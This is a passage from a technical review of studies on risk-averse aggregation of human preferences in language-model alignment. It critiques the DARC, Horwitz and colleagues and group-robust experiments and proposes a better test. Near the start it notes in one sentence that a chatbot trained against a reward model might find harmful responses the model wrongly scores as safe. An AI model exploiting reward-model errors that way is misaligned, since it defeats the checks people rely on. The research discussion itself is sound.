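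Siththaranjan and colleagues note that a developer who knows the criterion for each label could train two models and combine them. Their results table does not include this alternative, so it does not show how much worse the method performs because it has to infer the criterion. The experiment also scored only existing responses, whereas a chatbot trained against the low quantile might find harmful responses that the reward model wrongly scores as safe. Both the reward models and the jailbreaks date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

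A simulation in the same paper shows that standard training sometimes avoids divisive responses without a risk measure. Each alternative was a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility was a for everyone. Above 0.8, it was 2a for half the population and 0 for the other half, so the average was still a.

The Borda count of an alternative a is a + 0.1 when a is below 0.8 and a/2 + 0.05 when a is above 0.8. It drops from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, where people start to disagree, even though average utility keeps rising. The scores from standard training closely followed the Borda count. Averaging labels penalised the divisive alternatives because half the population ranked them below everything else. Averaging does not protect against divisive alternatives when only a small minority objects, as in the Pell Grant example.

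### Risk across real raters

*DARC* (March 2026) is the closest existing test of risk on w. Zou and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and apply entropic risk when choosing among its candidate responses. Five people rated each response from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it. The researchers chose raters for their different backgrounds and preferences.

They describe using some raters to choose a response and others to evaluate the choice. With five ratings per response, at most four can inform the choice.

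They tested three rules:

- DARC picks the response with the highest entropic value.
- DARC-τ does the same but excludes responses whose entropic value is too far below their average.
- DARC-ε takes all responses whose entropic value is close to the best and picks the one with the least disagreement.

The baseline picks the response with the highest estimated average. The results below are for prompts from MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots. The last column gives the average rating on the worst 10% of prompts.

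| | Average rating | Standard deviation between raters | Worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All prompts** | | | |
| Baseline | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| **The 20% with most disagreement** | | | |
| Baseline | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| DARC-τ | 8.11 | 0.65 | 7.35 |
| DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

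Average ratings rose along with the worst results, with one exception. When Zou and colleagues added DARC-ε to a model they had already trained to tolerate mislabelled preferences, its average rating over all prompts fell from 8.17 to 8.15, while its rating on the worst 10% of prompts rose from 7.20 to 7.60.

Surprisingly, a cautious rule beat the baseline on average ratings, which the baseline tries to maximise. This may be because the baseline's estimates were poor. A response can have the highest average among a few raters by luck, especially if opinions about it vary widely. Zou and colleagues themselves argue that a controversial response needs more ratings to confirm its quality. Penalising disagreement could then improve the choice for everyone, which is useful but different from protecting a minority while making the majority somewhat worse off.

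One example concerns whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, violates people's rights. The baseline's response argued one side forcefully and received ratings of 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4. DARC-ε chose a calmer legal explanation that received 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7.

With the paper's setting of τ = 1, the entropic values of these ratings are 2.5 for the first response and 6.9 for the second. The single rating of 1 gets 93% of the weight in the first response's value. But the plain averages are 5.0 and 7.2 (the paper gives the second as 7.6), so anyone who knew these ratings would choose the calmer response even without a risk measure.

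In the other examples, too, one response is generally better. In one, the baseline gave a long-winded proof of a simple rule about matrices, and in another it invented a third verse for a song that does not have one. A stronger test of risk aversion would use prompts where some raters strongly dislike the response with the highest average score.

The raters may have disagreed too little to provide many such prompts. Zou and colleagues found that the ratings of the most divisive of five candidates for each prompt had an average variance of 0.65 on MT-Bench and 0.74 on AlpacaEval 2.0, another set of test prompts. That is a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9 points on a ten-point scale.

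The table also doesn't directly measure how the least satisfied raters fared. The last column covers only the worst prompts, but it still averages over raters on each one. The standard deviation falls, but it counts unusually high ratings the same way as unusually low ones.

The size of the gains is uncertain too. The table implies that DARC-ε raised the average rating by 0.52 points, but a separate comparison of human ratings on 500 prompts gives only 0.13. On the 100 prompts with the most disagreement, the gain is 0.72 in the table and 0.35 in the separate comparison. Across all 500 prompts in the separate comparison, DARC-ε had the higher average rating on 259, tied on 166 and had the lower one on 75.

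Zou and colleagues also report a combined score, the average rating minus about twice the standard deviation. For the prompts with the most disagreement, they report 7.00 for DARC and 7.34 for DARC-ε, but their formula gives about 6.7 and 7.0. Even these lower scores are well above the baseline's 5.62.

### Reward-model scores in place of raters

Zou and colleagues also tested their substitute for human disagreement, which is the variation in a reward model's scores. They had a language model reword each response without changing its meaning, then scored all the versions. In this test, the risk measure acts on changes in wording rather than on differences between evaluators.

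Here the average did fall. The table compares the baseline with DARC-ε. The scores in the last row come from a different reward model, so they can't be compared with the others.

| Language model and prompts | Average reward, baseline | Average reward, DARC-ε | Spread, baseline | Spread, DARC-ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 4.53 | 4.46 | 6.50 | 5.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | 4.52 | 4.38 | 7.46 | 5.60 |
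| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.54 | 2.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 3.29 | 3.18 | 3.11 | 2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AlpacaEval | 6.31 | 6.18 | 3.14 | 2.53 |

Average reward fell by 0.07 to 0.14 over all prompts, and by 0.09 to 0.30 on the 20% of prompts with the most variable scores. DARC-ε chooses responses that have a small spread on this same measure, so the smaller spread is not independent evidence that the method works.

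The choice of risk measure made a large difference. On Qwen2.5-14B, choosing by CVaR lowered the average reward from 6.31 to 5.73 and barely raised the reward on the worst 10% of prompts, from 5.11 to 5.16. DARC-ε lowered the average much less and raised the worst 10% to 5.51. One likely reason is that CVaR at α = 0.1 uses only the lowest score when there are nine or fewer versions of a response, so a single badly scored rewording could rule out a good response.

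The substitute tracks human disagreement fairly well, with a rank correlation across prompts of 0.65, or 0.41 after adjusting for average reward and length. Of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement, 64 were also in the substitute's top 100.

The variation in a reward model's scores across rewordings can be too high or too low as a substitute for disagreement among raters. For a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, rewording the correct answer changed the score a lot, although the raters agreed about it. For a probability question, the response broke off before the final result and the raters disagreed sharply, but the scores hardly varied. Zou and colleagues recommend the substitute for finding prompts that people should check, not for measuring how much people disagree. The substitute also cannot identify which people would object to a response.

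### Risk over opposing responses

Horwitz and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of paired responses labeled for preference and for the severity of any harm. One judge model, PairJudge, supplied all the preferences during training, so there were no differences between evaluators and the experiment could not test the operator for risk on w from the paper's Appendix D.

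The main results instead come from risk over opponents. For each response, the method samples eight opposing responses and applies a risk measure to the eight win probabilities. CVaR at α = 0.25 averages the two lowest, and at α = 0.125 it uses only the lowest. Entropic risk at τ = 10 uses all eight, but if the response is ten percentage points less likely to beat one opponent than another, the first opponent gets 2.7 times the weight of the second.

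To evaluate a trained policy, Horwitz and colleagues compared its responses with those of the starting model, at five levels of randomness, and three other chatbots. A response won if PairJudge preferred it and a separate model rated it safer. They used four sets of prompts: a random set, a set where the preference and safety labels conflict, and sets with the most and least severe safety violations.

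The table gives the average win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts in each set, with the spreads reported in the paper. The training methods are IPO, Nash mirror descent (NMD) and extragradient (EG). Risk aversion in training applied to opponents, while the evaluation measured performance on the hardest prompts.

| Training method | Random | Conflict | Most severe | Least severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
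| IPO, risk-neutral | 27.1 ± 12.3 | 33.8 ± 9.7 | 57.2 ± 5.7 | 50.8 ± 7.0 |
| NMD, risk-neutral | 22.9 ± 7.8 | 28.0 ± 7.1 | 52.5 ± 5.3 | 39.2 ± 6.0 |
| EG, risk-neutral | 27.9 ± 8.3 | 32.4 ± 7.9 | 54.9 ± 5.2 | 41.2 ± 6.3 |
| IPO, entropic τ = 5 | 30.8 ± 8.5 | 37.1 ± 8.6 | 54.8 ± 6.3 | 48.8 ± 6.3 |
| IPO, entropic τ = 10 | 37.1 ± 9.5 | 40.3 ± 8.9 | 60.9 ± 4.8 | 53.6 ± 7.1 |
| EG, entropic τ = 5 | 36.8 ± 10.9 | 34.1 ± 7.0 | 57.2 ± 5.5 | 44.5 ± 6.7 |
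| IPO, CVaR α = 0.25 | 36.8 ± 9.1 | 37.2 ± 8.9 | 56.5 ± 5.6 | 49.4 ± 8.1 |
| IPO, CVaR α = 0.125 | 30.8 ± 9.6 | 34.2 ± 9.0 | 56.8 ± 5.4 | 48.6 ± 8.7 |

Entropic risk at τ = 10 gave the best result on every set. It beat risk-neutral IPO by 10.0 points on random prompts, 6.5 on conflict prompts, 3.7 on the most severe and 2.8 on the least severe. Each of these gains is smaller than the spread of the risk-neutral score, and with 100 prompts the worst 12.5% is only 12 or 13 prompts. Comparing the methods prompt by prompt might measure the gains more precisely, since they were all tested on the same prompts.

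The other settings were less consistent. Horwitz and colleagues call the risk-adjusted methods "Pareto-dominant", meaning at least as good in every respect and better in some. But on the worst quarter of prompts, their five risk-trained policies did worse than risk-neutral IPO in 7 of 20 comparisons:

| Change from risk-neutral IPO, worst 25% of prompts | Random | Conflict | Most severe | Least severe |
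|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, entropic τ = 5 | +2.1 | +3.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| IPO, entropic τ = 10 | +6.6 | +6.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 |
| EG, entropic τ = 5 | +6.3 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −4.7 |
| IPO, CVaR α = 0.25 | +6.3 | +1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| IPO, CVaR α = 0.125 | +2.2 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

Extragradient with entropic risk looks better when compared with risk-neutral extragradient, which it beat on the worst 12.5% of prompts in all four sets. But only the τ = 10 setting improved on risk-neutral IPO in all four, and a developer would not have known in advance to choose it.

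Horwitz and colleagues found that risk aversion did not lower average performance. On random prompts, the policies trained with entropic risk at τ = 10 and CVaR at α = 0.25 matched or exceeded a risk-neutral policy's average win rate against every opponent. Their safety win rates were one to three points higher. However, PairJudge supplied both the training preferences and the judgments behind these win rates, so people might have judged average quality differently.

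### One opponent or eight

The risk-neutral methods in the two tables above sampled one opponent for each update, while the risk-trained ones sampled eight. Even with a plain average instead of a risk measure, sampling more opponents makes each win-rate estimate more reliable and training less noisy, although it does not change the policy that training aims for.

A fairer comparison has both the risk-trained and risk-neutral methods sample eight opponents. The appendix describes their results on random prompts as "largely indistinguishable." Both did far better than methods that sampled one opponent. Much of the ten-point gain on random prompts could therefore come from the larger sample.

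Risk aversion seems to help on harder prompts. With eight opponents for every method, the risk-trained policies outperformed the others on the conflict prompts, and more clearly on the most severe ones. Entropic risk at τ = 10 ranked first on three of the four sets over the worst quarter of prompts. These results are better evidence for risk aversion with respect to opponents than the tables above, but they still do not concern disagreement between evaluators.

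Some other large differences in the paper have little to do with risk. The public version of EGPO, an earlier extragradient method, scored 4.8 on the worst 12.5% of random prompts. Horwitz and colleagues retrained it with their own setup, and it scored 27.9. Training details thus raised the score by 23 points without any risk measure. The risk-trained IPO policies also moved slightly further from the reference model than the risk-neutral ones, which could account for some of their advantage.

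The paper reports similar improvements across many kinds of harm, from privacy violations to human trafficking. But it divides the 100 most severe prompts into 17 categories of about six each, so the worst quarter of a category contains only one or two prompts, too few to show reliably that every category improved.

In a separate simulation with known preferences, Horwitz and colleagues tested their correction for the bias that small samples cause in estimates of entropic risk. With 15 opponents per estimate, the correction lowered the squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 130, it made almost no difference. They did not test fewer than 15, although preference datasets rarely have even ten evaluators per prompt.

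### Weighting severe prompts

Horwitz and colleagues also trained two policies that they present as examples of group risk. The groups are four severity levels: safe, low, medium and high. The first method, which they call gDRO, weights these levels in the fixed ratio 1:2:4:8, so the high level gets 53% of the weight and the safe level 7%, however well the model does on each. Despite its name, this method is ordinary training with more weight on severe cases, not group DRO.

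The second method applies CVaR at α = 0.25 across the same severity levels, and it does respond to the model's losses. But severity is a property of the training example, and the data do not contain different evaluators' preferences between the same two responses. Like other ways of weighting training examples, this method does not change how the model resolves disagreement within a prompt. According to the appendix, the risk covers the mix of safety categories, not variation between annotators.

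On random prompts, both group methods scored a few points below the policies trained with risk over opponents. On severe prompts, the group methods did better than the risk-neutral methods but were less consistent than the policies trained with risk over opponents. This is some evidence that emphasising severe examples helps on severe prompts. It does not show whether the operator in Appendix D would help a group whose preferences differ from the majority's.

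### Groups with different preferences

Chakraborty and colleagues tested a policy on groups that want different things. In one experiment, a simulated majority preferred film reviews with a positive tone and a minority preferred short ones. Across their experiments, max-min training raised win rates by more than 16% on average compared with standard training, and by more than 33% for minority groups, without making the majority worse off.

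The choice of preferences probably explains why the majority lost nothing. A review can be both positive and short, so one policy can please both groups. In the running example, type 1 prefers A to B and type 2 prefers B to A, so no policy can give one type more of its favourite without giving the other less. Max-min training would be harder to justify there, because it would lower the majority's win rate. The film reviews are an easier case, but they usefully show that standard training can miss a compromise that takes almost nothing from the majority.

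Ramesh and colleagues trained a model on survey answers from several countries and named the country in the prompt. Their group-robust method improved results for the countries the model had fitted worst and narrowed the differences in loss between countries. Because the prompt named the country, the experiment shows that giving a poorly fitted group extra weight helps a model learn that group's preferences. It does not show that extra weight helps find one answer for everyone.

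### An experiment that would test risk on w

None of these experiments trains a policy on risk-adjusted win rates across evaluators who disagree about the same responses. To do so, a developer would need each evaluator to judge several pairs of responses to the same prompt, and some evaluators to judge a pair twice so that the developer could estimate momentary error. Community Alignment, where many people labelled some of the same prompts, could be a starting point if enough of its annotators judged overlapping sets of responses.

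The developer would then train policies that differ only in the risk measure on w. All should use the same number of opponents and the same β, since Horwitz and colleagues' results show how easily other differences can be mistaken for an effect of risk. A fixed opponent would also prevent self-play from favouring whichever response the policy already gives most often.

A useful control would shuffle the evaluators' identities separately for each pair. This leaves every marginal preference unchanged but breaks the link between each person's answers on different pairs. In the running example, every shuffled evaluator would on average have a win rate of 0.617 for A and 0.547 for B. With exact win rates and β = 0.1, worst-case training would make the odds of A over B 2.0 times their reference value, the same as averaging. With the real identities, it would make them 0.14 times that value. If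 risk aversion helped just as much after shuffling, the benefit would have to come from something other than lasting differences between people, such as better handling of noise.

New evaluators should judge the results, and the developer should choose the groups before seeing the evaluators' answers. The main outcomes would be the average win rate and the win rate within each group. A score for the worst prompts, which Zou and colleagues and Horwitz and colleagues both report, would not be enough, because it can improve while the same people remain dissatisfied on every prompt. Evaluators could also rate how much worse the rejected response was, which win rates do not measure.

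Smaller effects take more judgements to detect. In the running example, switching from averaging to the worst case raises type 2's win rate from 0.42 to 0.66. About 64 independent judgements from type 2 for each policy would give an 80% chance of detecting a change that large at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a change of five percentage points would take nearly 1,600, so if type 2 makes up 30% of the population and each person gives one judgement, the developer would have to recruit over 5,000 people at random for each policy.
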